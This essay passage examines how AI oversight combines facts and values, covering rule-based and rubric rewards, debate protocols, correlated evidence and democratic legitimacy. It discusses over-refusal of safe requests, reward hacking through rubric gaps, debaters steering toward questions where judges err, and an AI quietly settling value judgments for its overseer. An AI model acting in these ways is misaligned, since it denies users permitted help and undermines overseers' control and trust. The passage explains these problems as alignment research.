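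This outcome is good evidence for splitting the question but weak evidence for the weights. The chosen bullet beat the old one on all three dimensions, so any set of positive weights would have favoured it. The weights could matter only in the choice among the new bullets, for instance if another candidate stopped people more effectively but injured them more. In that case, equal weights would not have been neutral, and a police officer and a resident worried about police shootings could each reasonably object to them.

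The experts' rating of a bullet for serious injury also nearly determined their rating of it for harm to bystanders, and vice versa. If the two ratings rose together, whatever they had in common made up two thirds of the score. That weight might be right, because the person the police shoot and the bystander are different people. But if the experts inferred both ratings from one physical property, such as penetration, a mistake about that property would count twice.

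Adelman later concluded that policymakers should make the value judgments, experts should make the factual ones, and analytical methods should combine them. *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, which Hammond co-wrote in 1992, argues more broadly that when people don't use explicit methods to handle scientific uncertainty, they fail to separate facts from values, which wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

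An explicit formula also has the advantage of applying the same weights every time. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments in which pairs of people with different ways of judging a problem had to agree on joint answers. Over many rounds their approaches became more alike, but they kept disagreeing because each person applied the new approach less consistently. In research that Berndt Brehmer reviewed in 1976, this inconsistency caused more of the conflict than real differences in approach did.

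### Rule-based rewards

AI developers use weighted sums to train models. In 2024, OpenAI researchers wanted to teach a chatbot which requests to refuse and how to refuse them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply. Two examples are that the reply contains a short apology and that it uses judgmental language. A grading model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and a formula combined the estimates:

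total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

Each *φ* is a feature of the reply, usually the probability that one proposition about it is true. The helpfulness score comes from a separate model trained on people's preferences. Training pushes the chatbot towards replies with a higher total reward. The researchers used between 18 and 23 features, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse outright or decline with empathy.

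They fitted the weights to a ranking. For each prompt they generated four replies of known quality. If the chatbot should refuse, for example, the ranking put a polite refusal first, flawed refusals next, and a reply with forbidden content last. A program then looked for weights that minimised this penalty, averaged over pairs of replies:

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse reply − reward of the better reply)

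The penalty is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

These weights reproduce a ranking that OpenAI's policy had already fixed, so they are not measurements. If the policy had ranked a preachy refusal below forbidden content, the same program would have searched for weights to match that ranking. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated about the policy, and do not study how to design it. Moving the value judgment from the weights to the ranking is probably still an improvement, because people can more easily say which of two replies is better than how many points an apology deserves.

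Researchers on the team, who did not know which model had written which reply, judged the results:

| Training data | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, a kind of average that falls sharply if either one is low. It gives both goals equal weight, so the comparison itself depends on a choice of weights. The model trained on human ratings never produced unsafe content but refused 15.3% of safe requests. The rule-based model's failure rates were 2.7% for unsafe content and 3.0% for needless refusals. If an overseer added up the failure rates and counted unsafe content as more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal,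 they would prefer the model trained on human ratings.

Explicit rules were easier to correct than human ratings. The first model trained on the human safety ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers discovered this only after training and had to repair the data. The exact weights mattered less. In a test on smaller models, fitted weights achieved an F1 of 94.1, while two simple hand-picked sets achieved 93.1 and 92.9.

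Mu and colleagues say the method suits behaviour that people can break into clear, easily judged propositions. They expect it to be harder to use for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

### Criteria that make up for one another

Developers have since extended the approach to open-ended tasks by using the weighted sum of an answer's rubric scores as the training reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this sum as the default and lists several ways to set the weights. Rubric designers can choose them, or developers can learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among the criteria, or adapt them during training. The choice affects whose values count, because weights chosen by designers reflect their own priorities, while weights learned from preferences reflect the raters'. Weights derived from correlations need not reflect anyone's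 view of what is important.

Testing can also hide a value judgment. *RUBAS* (2026) presents a method for training AI agents to act safely, using a rubric whose dimensions each have a weight between 0 and 3. The researchers chose the weights through an ablation study, which compares versions of a system with parts changed or removed, and let them vary by task type. But someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety before they can say which version is best, and the weights were supposed to express that decision.

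A weighted sum also lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack. An invented rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 points each for a likely explanation, plain language, a kind tone and brevity. A reply that leaves out the ambulance but meets every other criterion earns 8 of 13 points, while one that tells the user to call an ambulance and meets only one other criterion earns 7. Training would favour the reply that might let the user die. A model that learns to exploit such gaps is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

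Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some criteria as essential and sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one of them or only partly meets two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines grouping criteria so that they count only if all of them hold. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps how criteria depend on one another and adjusts the scores to match. Without this adjustment, a rubric might reward a reply for clearly explaining a source that does not exist.

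Calling a criterion essential is a strong value judgment, because it means nothing else can make up for failing it. That seems right for the ambulance. But if a city treated "no bus passenger loses time" as essential, one late bus would outweigh ten prevented deaths.

The details of the formula matter too. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for one good feature and subtracts 3 and 2 points for two faults. The standard formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replaces negative totals with zero, so an empty reply and a reply with both faults and no good feature both score 0. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for each fault avoided, so the empty reply scores 0.5 and the faulty one 0. Only the second formula rewards the model more for saying nothing than for causing harm.

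Some criteria don't apply to a particular answer. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that its grader sometimes had to apply a rule about animal protection to a conversation about cyber crime. Each rule's score was the probability that the grader answers "yes" minus the probability that it answers "no". Both probabilities are low when a rule is irrelevant, so the rule has little effect on the total.

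### When adding gives the wrong answer

Adding factors together is valid only if the importance of one does not depend on the level of another. Sometimes this condition fails for purely factual reasons. The lower speed limit would prevent 10 deaths, and the planned pedestrian crossings would prevent 4 of those same deaths. A city that added the two effects would expect to prevent 14 deaths, but the two together would prevent only 10. An AI system can avoid this error by modelling both measures together. The problem is harder to fix when how much people value one factor depends on the level of another.

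In his 1988 paper "The Additive Fallacy", the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticized the assumption that each feature of a case contributes a fixed amount wherever it occurs. Philosophers often rely on this assumption when they test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. If killing seems no worse than letting die in one such pair, they may conclude that the difference never matters. But killing usually seems worse than letting someone die, even though a person under murderous attack may be equally justified in killing the attacker or letting him die. Kagan also asked why features should combine by addition rather than, for instance, multiplication, where one factor at zero cancels the effect of the others.

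Consent shows the problem in numbers. Suppose an overseer rates how bad four events are on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| **No injury** | Two boxers spar and nobody gets hurt: 0 | Two strangers pass in the street: 0 |
| **Broken nose** | A boxer breaks an opponent's nose in a match: 2 | A stranger breaks someone's nose in the street: 10 |

A weighted sum has to add the same amount for a broken nose whether or not there was consent, but the overseer's ratings rise by 2 with consent and by 10 without. Even the best fit by least squares, the usual method, gives ratings of −2 for the sparring, 2 for the strangers passing, 4 for the boxing injury and 8 for the assault. Each is wrong by 2 points, and two strangers walking past each other get the same rating that the overseer gave the boxing injury. Matching the overseer's ratings requires an extra term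 of 8 points that applies only when there is an injury and no consent.

This also weakens a common argument for weighted sums, that they predict human judgments well. In one of Hammond's early examples, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. A weighted sum of four features, fitted to each clinician's judgments of half the patients, predicted that clinician's judgments of the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. But the wrong ratings in the consent example correlate at 0.87 with the overseer's own. A weighted sum can therefore predict someone's judgments well without combining the factors as that person does. Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasised this type of model.

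The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan. On his view, called *holism about reasons*, a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count against it in another. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the object's looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Pleasure usually makes an action better, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

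OpenAI's rule-based rewards deal with a simple version of this problem. A statement of refusal is desirable when the chatbot should refuse and undesirable when it should comply, so the researchers used different rules and features for each type of request. Some features multiply the probabilities of individual traits rather than adding them. For instance, a reply scores highly as "ideal" only if it probably has all the desired traits and none of the undesired ones.

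Critics of holism reply that a feature would keep its weight if people described it fully. "Injury" may vary in importance, but "injury without consent" might always count the same. Dancy answers that no such description is ever complete. The overseer might also care whether someone consented under threat, was a child, or agreed to a different kind of fight. In practice, however, a list of exceptions only has to cover the cases that occur. A rubric for refusals may need few exceptions, while one for moral advice may need too many to write down.

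An overseer can test for this dependence by making the same trade-off under different conditions. Suppose an overseer would normally accept 250,000 hours of delay to prevent a death, but would accept 400,000 if drivers had voted for the lower limit, because the drivers had agreed to the delay. The weight then depends on consent, and an AI system that used one fixed figure would misrepresent this overseer in at least one of the two cases.

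### Options that are hard to rank

A formula with extra terms still gives each option a single number, so one of any two options must score higher, or they must tie. Some philosophers think certain options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. Joseph Raz proposed a test for this in 1986. Suppose a traveller cannot say whether Alaska or Bali would be the better vacation. If the two were equal, a $50 discount on Bali would make Bali better. Many people would still be undecided even with the discount, which suggests the options were not equal.

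Alternatively, the traveller may have a preference that they haven't worked out. More information might then settle the matter, but it would not if the two vacations really were incomparable. These situations are hard to tell apart from outside, and in both of them scores of 71.3 and 71.2 are more precise than the traveller's values.

The debate rules that Irving and colleagues proposed let a debater argue that two options, such as Alaska and Bali, are too different to compare. A weighted sum will pick a winner even if the difference is tiny. An AI system could instead report only the comparisons that hold under every set of weights the overseer considers reasonable. The Denver bullet would have passed that test against the old one. If no speed limit passes, the city still has to set one, but the overseer would know that the choice had not come from the formula.

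### Correct verdicts and missed faults

Another way to combine subanswers is a veto, in which a single failure decides the verdict. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, used one to test whether language models can judge the values expressed in a text. They collected 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages, on subjects such as migration, religion and national identity. Native speakers checked each answer against seven checkpoints, and the answer counted as appropriate only if it passed all of them.

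Three checkpoints depended on the issue. If there was a legal, scientific or ethical consensus under the researchers' scheme, annotators checked, for example, whether the answer excused misconduct. They checked for missing perspectives on issues the researchers classed as open to legitimate disagreement. The other four checkpoints applied to individual sentences and covered false facts, sensitive examples used as inappropriate analogies, insulting language and dangerous advice.

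Ten leading models received the same checkpoints. Their overall verdicts had F1 scores of 81% to 87%, but they scored only 22.7% to 32.0% on the checkpoint for controversial or sensitive examples. In this study, F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged answers that had the fault, with *recall*, the share of faulty answers that the model flagged.

When a single objection is enough to reject an answer, the overall verdict can be correct even if the judgments behind it are wrong. For example, if an answer contains an insult, a model that misses the insult but objects to a harmless analogy still correctly rejects the answer. Someone who splits a judgment to make each part easier to trust should therefore test the parts separately.

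The overall scores are also less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that about 65% of the answers were inappropriate, so a model that rejected every answer would have an F1 of about 79%. The low checkpoint scores may exaggerate the models' weakness, because F1 tends to be low for rare faults even when a model has some ability to detect them. The gap between the two sets of scores is therefore a poor measure of how much worse the models are at judging individual checkpoints than at judging whole answers.

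The checkpoints improved every model's accuracy. The models judged 69% to 76% of answers correctly with only a definition of appropriate values, and 74% to 83% with the checkpoints. But the veto made some models much too strict. The share of appropriate answers that GPT-5.2 accepted fell from 92% to 37%, while the share of inappropriate answers it caught rose from 58% to 95%. Even small errors add up under a veto. If each of seven checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and the errors are independent, the veto rejects 30% of good answers.

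These results come from cases that people could agree on. When two annotators disagreed, a third native speaker tried to reconcile their judgments, and if that failed, the researchers replaced the example. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well models would combine judgments on questions where people remain divided.

### Evidence with shared errors

Combining evidence about a single factual subclaim can also go wrong. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that existing oversight methods, including debate and amplification, have no satisfactory way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. Irving, who helped invent debate, co-wrote the paper.

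Suppose AI agents study whether the next AI system is safe and write ten papers, each with some evidence that the system is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them fails. People could then be far too confident in the system even though the uncertainty stated in each paper was correct.

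Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that drivers will obey a lower speed limit, then reads ten studies whose results are each twice as likely if drivers will obey as if they will not. If the studies are independent, the odds that drivers will obey become 2<sup>10</sup> to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten analysed the same speed-camera records in the same way, they count as only one study, and the probability is 67%. An AI system that checked each study separately would find nothing wrong in either case.

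Bowkis and colleagues note that debate usually treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which each step has to hold. Correlated errors can do only limited damage to such an argument, because the chance that any step is false is at most the sum of the steps' individual chances of being false. This limit doesn't apply when a claim rests on accumulated evidence, because the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the pieces are. A debater could point out that ten studies used the same records, but only if the debater knew it. Some correlations are unknown, and a group of papers can be dependent even when no two are correlated.

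Using AI agents makes the problem worse, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes and can produce more research than people can compare. An overseer could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, but would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using networks that map how uncertain claims depend on one another, as safety analysts do in engineering. They also propose that an agent summarize the findings of a large body of research in a few new papers. A separate agent would test these papers by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.

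Their argument concerns AI safety, but correlated errors also affect trade-offs between values, and ignoring the correlation can make an overseer too cautious as well as too confident. Suppose the deaths prevented and the hours added by the 30 km/h limit are both proportional to how many drivers obey it. With full compliance the limit prevents 10 deaths and adds 2 million hours, and with half compliance it prevents 5 deaths and adds 1 million. Either way it adds 200,000 hours per death prevented, so an overseer who accepts up to 250,000 should approve it. But if an AI system reports the two ranges separately, as 5 to 10 deaths and 1 to 2 million hours, a cautious overseer might combine 5 deaths with 2 million hours. That combination cannot occur, but it gives 400,000 hours per death prevented, so the overseer would reject the limit.

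## What is left for the human to decide

People who hope to split value-laden questions into factual subclaims expect only a small value judgment to be left over. "Small" could mean that few questions remain, that they are easy, or that their answers have little effect on the verdict. An overseer who is told that the remaining value judgment is small may assume all three, but one can be true without the others.

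### One question that settles everything

Suppose the city plans to lower the speed limit on only some of its main roads. In this version of the example, again with invented numbers, the lower limit adds 1,000,000 hours of travel a year and prevents between 2 and 6 deaths. Nobody can yet be more precise. The *break-even rate* is the number of travel hours that preventing one death would have to be worth for the plan's benefit to equal the added travel time. It is about 167,000 hours if the plan prevents 6 deaths (1,000,000 / 6), and 500,000 if it prevents 2.

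Each overseer also has a personal rate, the most hours they would give up to prevent one death:

| Overseer's rate (hours per death) | Deaths the plan must prevent | If it prevents 2 | If it prevents 4 | If it prevents 6 |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 200,000 | 5 | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| 400,000 | 2.5 | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| 600,000 | 1.7 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

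Neither a trial on a few streets nor a debate about compliance would change the first and last overseers' answers. The two in the middle have rates between 167,000 and 500,000, so their verdicts depend on the facts.

Asking a rough version of the value question first can therefore save work. Most people would find it easier to say whether their rate is below 167,000, above 500,000 or in between than to name a figure. Research can then make the question easier. If a trial narrowed the estimate to between 3 and 5 deaths, the overseer with a rate of 400,000 could approve the plan at once. If it showed that the plan prevents exactly 4, every overseer would only have to say whether their rate is above or below 250,000. But that answer would decide the whole verdict, and someone who wavers between 240,000 and 260,000 would find it no easier to give than before.

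Some questions are hard to answer but barely affect the verdict. An overseer might struggle to decide whether the death of a speeding driver counts as much as the death of a pedestrian. If speeding drivers make up one in forty of the deaths prevented, leaving them out would lower the count from 4 to 3.9 and raise the break-even rate from 250,000 to 256,000, and few overseers would change their verdict as a result.

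Small judgments can also add up to change a verdict. Suppose there are ten, such as whether waiting in the rain is worse than sitting in a car and whether visitors' time counts in full. If each adds the equivalent of 50,000 hours to the time lost, no single one changes any verdict in the table. Together they raise the total to 1,500,000 hours and the lowest break-even rate to 250,000, so the overseer with a rate of 200,000 would reject the plan whatever the facts turned out to be. An AI system that settled all ten because each was too minor to mention would have made that decision for the overseer.

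Keeping the list of questions short also requires some idea beforehand of what the overseer values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person could be asked to make endless comparisons, so choosing a few requires a theory of what values are. For example, to find out whether somebody values integrity, an interviewer has to know that choices between truth and kindness would reveal it. The break-even question assumes that the overseer cares about deaths and hours and will trade one for the other. Someone who thinks the city has no right to slow drivers down without a vote may have no rate at which they would trade them.

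Debate theory can accommodate a single decisive value question, because a verdict that depends on one premise is stable in the sense that prover-estimator debate requires. The verdict becomes unstable when any one of many judgments could overturn it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol in which a debater loses if the opponent shows that an argument is too sensitive in this way. Having few questions therefore helps, even if each is decisive.

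### Allowing for human error

People can be wrong in ways that asking again does not fix. If overseers always underestimate small risks, averaging a thousand of their answers will reproduce the mistake. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a version of debate that tolerates some errors of this kind:

1. Assume that people answer at most a small fraction of leaf questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Irving calls this fraction *ε*.
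2. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it.
3. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to reject the human answer. The set may cover no more than a fraction *ε* of all questions.
4. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives the worst set of changes Bob could make. Real human errors are no more numerous or damaging than Bob's changes, so an argument that survives his changes should also survive those errors.

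Suppose Alice argues that the lower limit would cause only short delays at most junctions. There are 400 junctions, with one leaf question about each, and people would answer "short" for 380 of them. If these are the only questions and *ε* is 1%, Bob may change four answers, which leaves 376 "short" answers, so Alice still wins. If her argument instead required a short delay at every junction, Bob could defeat it by changing one answer.

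*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) makes a similar assumption for a method with one AI system and no opponent. The result must stay the same if a small fraction of human answers is wrong, and the paper suggests achieving this by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. A majority is likely to be right more often than one person on a question about a junction, but taking the majority on how many hours a death is worth amounts to holding a vote, and whoever picked the voters may have determined the result.

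In Irving's protocol, Bob cannot write out every question he would reject, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Sampling other questions would show whether the copy rejects too many. However, the copy would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

### A fraction of which questions?

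The claim that people err on at most 1% of questions depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguishes the *natural* distribution, the questions people normally face, from the *induced* distribution, the leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. The two could be very different, because debaters trained to win may steer towards strange questions. If people err on only 1% of ordinary questions, but half of all debates end on questions from that 1%, the judge will be wrong about half the time. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the debaters, but they may not know the natural one. For either distribution, it remains an assumption that people are right on all but a small fraction of questions.

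In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could choose *ε*. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Dai objected that many of the questions that matter have no correct answers to compare with the human ones, so nobody can measure how often people are wrong.

Dai added an analogy from computer science. No general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, but in the analogy Alice has an oracle that always knows. She wants to use it to show that one particular program stops. Bob can reject every answer that bears on this program, since those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Alice then cannot establish anything she could not have proved without the oracle. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was.

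Irving answered the question about *ε* in two parts. First, developers could get some idea of the error rate by comparing people's quick answers with the more accurate ones they sometimes give with more time, expertise or a larger team. This requires knowing which distribution to sample from. Second, developers could set *ε* by what the system can still achieve. They would raise it until the system stopped making progress on the task they care about, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It would give the system as much protection as it could have while still making progress, without showing that this was enough.

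Irving's first answer works for facts that take a lot of work to establish. A team of engineers with a month to spare will probably estimate a junction's delays better than one person with a minute. Dai's analogy is relevant to the speed-limit trade-off. Under the natural distribution, questions about trading travel time against lives are a tiny fraction of the questions people get asked, so Bob could reject all of them, however Alice phrased them. She could then never establish to an overseer in the middle of the table that the plan's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Under the induced distribution, debates about speed limits might end on that question so often that Bob is not allowed to reject it. The overseer's answer would then stand, but only because the protocol assumes it is right.

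### What counts as an error about values

Whether that assumption makes sense depends on whether someone can be wrong about how many hours a death is worth. They can be, in several ordinary senses. An overseer may type 25,000 instead of 250,000, or give a different rate after lunch for no reason they can name. They may also have misunderstood the facts, for example by not realizing that a million hours, which sounds like an enormous loss, comes to one minute per trip if 200,000 people each make 300 trips a year on these roads. If learning this changes the overseer's rate, their original judgment was non-basic in Sen's sense.

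A less obvious mistake is for people to overlook something they would recognise as important if they noticed it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor to argue that one value can correct "an error or omission" in another. A person who moves to the correcting value would then seem to have learned something. For instance, a planner who cared about keeping traffic moving might come to think that the real aim was to let people get around, including those who walk.

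Developers could measure some of these mistakes by asking overseers the same question twice, or by giving them more facts and more time. The share of answers that changed would be a rough substitute for *ε*. But it would only measure how stable the answers are, so an overseer with a firm prejudice against pedestrians would score perfectly. Calling the later answer better also requires a standard. Edelman and colleagues make this point about economists who try to correct for bias or missing information in people's preferences. The economists have to use a judgment from outside those preferences to decide what counts as full information or which circumstances distort a choice.

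None of these senses applies when two well-informed, consistent people have thought for a long time and still give rates of 200,000 and 400,000. Someone who believes in moral truths may say that at least one of them is wrong, but there is no agreed way to find out which, so this belief doesn't give developers a usable error rate.

An overseer's answer may also depend on having just talked to an AI system. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, 2026) studied 53 adults averaging about 23 years old. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) isolated the effect of conversation by having participants either discuss a dilemma with a language model or only read a fixed reply. They also gave advice on a different dilemma without AI before and after this, and completed a questionnaire about their values at each of the three stages. Talking with the model temporarily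 shifted their priorities towards personal concerns. The two studies' findings differ on how long such effects last, perhaps because they measured different things.

This is another reason to ask overseers for their rate before the AI system presents its analysis. Asking early also makes it harder for them to pick a rate that gives a particular verdict, which is easy once they have seen the break-even figures.

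### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues used their idea of correcting a value to look for agreement among people who seemed to disagree. In 2024 they published a trial with 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants considered how ChatGPT should answer one of three questions. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a son do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol carried on 6 January 2021. The method has three steps:

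1. **Interview.** A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to when making a similar choice. It keeps only considerations that matter for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion might want it to be open and to be intimate, but only intimacy is part of what they value about the evening. The chatbot writes the results on a *values card*.
2. **Compare.** GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
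3. **Connect.** If most of them agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The values and arrows together form the *moral graph*.

The interviews were meant to find out what lay behind slogans such as "pro-choice". A participant who used that slogan might explain that the chatbot should help the girl make her own decision without pushing any other agenda. A religious participant might want it to help her find someone with more life experience to talk to, and a single reply could do both.

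The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants typically took 15 minutes, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages, which follows chains of arrows instead of counting each vote separately. In the abortion case, the value that participants with relevant personal experience expressed most often rose towards the top as more people took part. It did not rise when the researchers simply counted votes. About 4% of the time, they found a conflict they could not resolve and left it out of the graph.

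That 4% probably greatly understates how much real disagreement about values remains. The interviews had already excluded slogans, rules and preferences, where much of the conflict lay. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might have swayed people. They also say the method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side can win only if the other loses. The participants agreed about how a chatbot should talk to someone in distress, which is much easier than agreeing about whether abortion should be legal.

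Applied to the speed limit, a moral graph might show that most people consider it wiser to protect those who cannot protect themselves than to keep traffic moving. That would help an AI system explain the choice, but it would not provide a rate for trading travel time against safety. People who agree on which value is wiser could still differ by hundreds of thousands of hours in how much delay they would accept.

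Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on a moral graph when they published the trial. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord later described a project to generate synthetic data and fine-tune an open-source model. The project raised $5,550 and is listed as complete. In 2025 Edelman and colleagues treated the moral graph as one example of a broader programme, *thick models of value*, which would record why people hold their values and how those values fit together. They described such models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

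### Who decides when people differ

When people's rates differ and no further fact or discussion would make them agree, somebody has to choose a rule for combining the rates, and the verdict can depend on that choice even when the facts and everyone's values are fixed. Suppose three overseers have rates of 100,000, 200,000 and 600,000 hours, and the plan prevents exactly 4 deaths, so the break-even rate is 250,000. The plan passes if they use their average rate, 300,000, but fails if they use the median, 200,000, or take a majority vote.

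In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) considers who may make such choices in US government agencies, which had reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Caputo argues that AI can greatly improve routine decisions under fixed criteria, such as whether an applicant qualifies for disability benefits, and can help with technical rulemaking, such as setting air quality standards. But prominent trade-offs between values, such as privacy against security, need democratic legitimation "that technical systems, no matter how capable, cannot supply", according to Caputo.

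For trade-offs of the third type, Caputo wants AI to clarify the decision without making it, by showing what each option would sacrifice and who would win or lose. The danger is "value laundering", in which officials present a political choice as the neutral output of a machine. As a safeguard, agencies would have to document how they set any value-laden number in an AI system, including the weights given to different factors and the error rates they tolerate. This would cover most of the places where value choices could enter the speed-limit analysis unnoticed.

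The three types are harder to separate than they look. Caputo's account of technical rulemaking includes the question of how much cost is justified to reduce a risk, which is the speed-limit question. As with Jasanoff's border between science and policy, who answers it would depend on how it is labeled. Caputo also acknowledges that Congress often cannot or will not settle value trade-offs and that agencies then do so without clear authority, so requiring democratic legitimation does not ensure that an elected body will provide it.

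*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that public deliberation about research priorities would still matter even if an AI system could work out what the public wants, perhaps better than politicians do. It draws an analogy with elections. Even if an AI system could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. This is persuasive for a city's speed limit, which people must obey even if they oppose it. It has less force for the countless minor judgments in a chatbot's replies, on which nobody could hold an election. The paper also accepts that full deliberation is demanding and that communities reserve it for important decisions.

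AI could still help people deliberate. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends using it to find information and understand other people's positions, while keeping it at a distance from formal decisions. It warns against speeding up deliberation itself, since people need time to reconsider their views. An overseer who judges hundreds of answers a day does not have enough time to do this.

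The companies that build general-purpose assistants currently make most of the value judgments that remain after the factual subclaims are separated out. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that writing a model's principles carefully does not give a company democratic authority. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model, and the resulting list emphasized impartiality and accessibility more than the company's own list did.

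OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec went further, because the company changed its rules in response. But its internal reviewers still decided which proposals to adopt, postpone or reject. It was reasonable for them to keep this power, since participants had judged single replies without weighing one principle against another or considering risks such as mass political manipulation. But the company did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so they had no say in the trade-offs the reviewers made.

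Other proposals would have people outside AI companies make the decision. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public help draft, test and revise the principles of publicly owned models, which have a democratic mandate that commercial developers lack. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a representative citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

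An assembly could not vote on every street, but it could set a rate, say 250,000 hours of delay per death prevented, and have an AI system apply it to a hundred roads. Anyone could then see the rate and campaign to change it. But if the members would accept longer delays near schools, a single rate would misrepresent their views, and they would have to work out such exceptions before the system began applying it.
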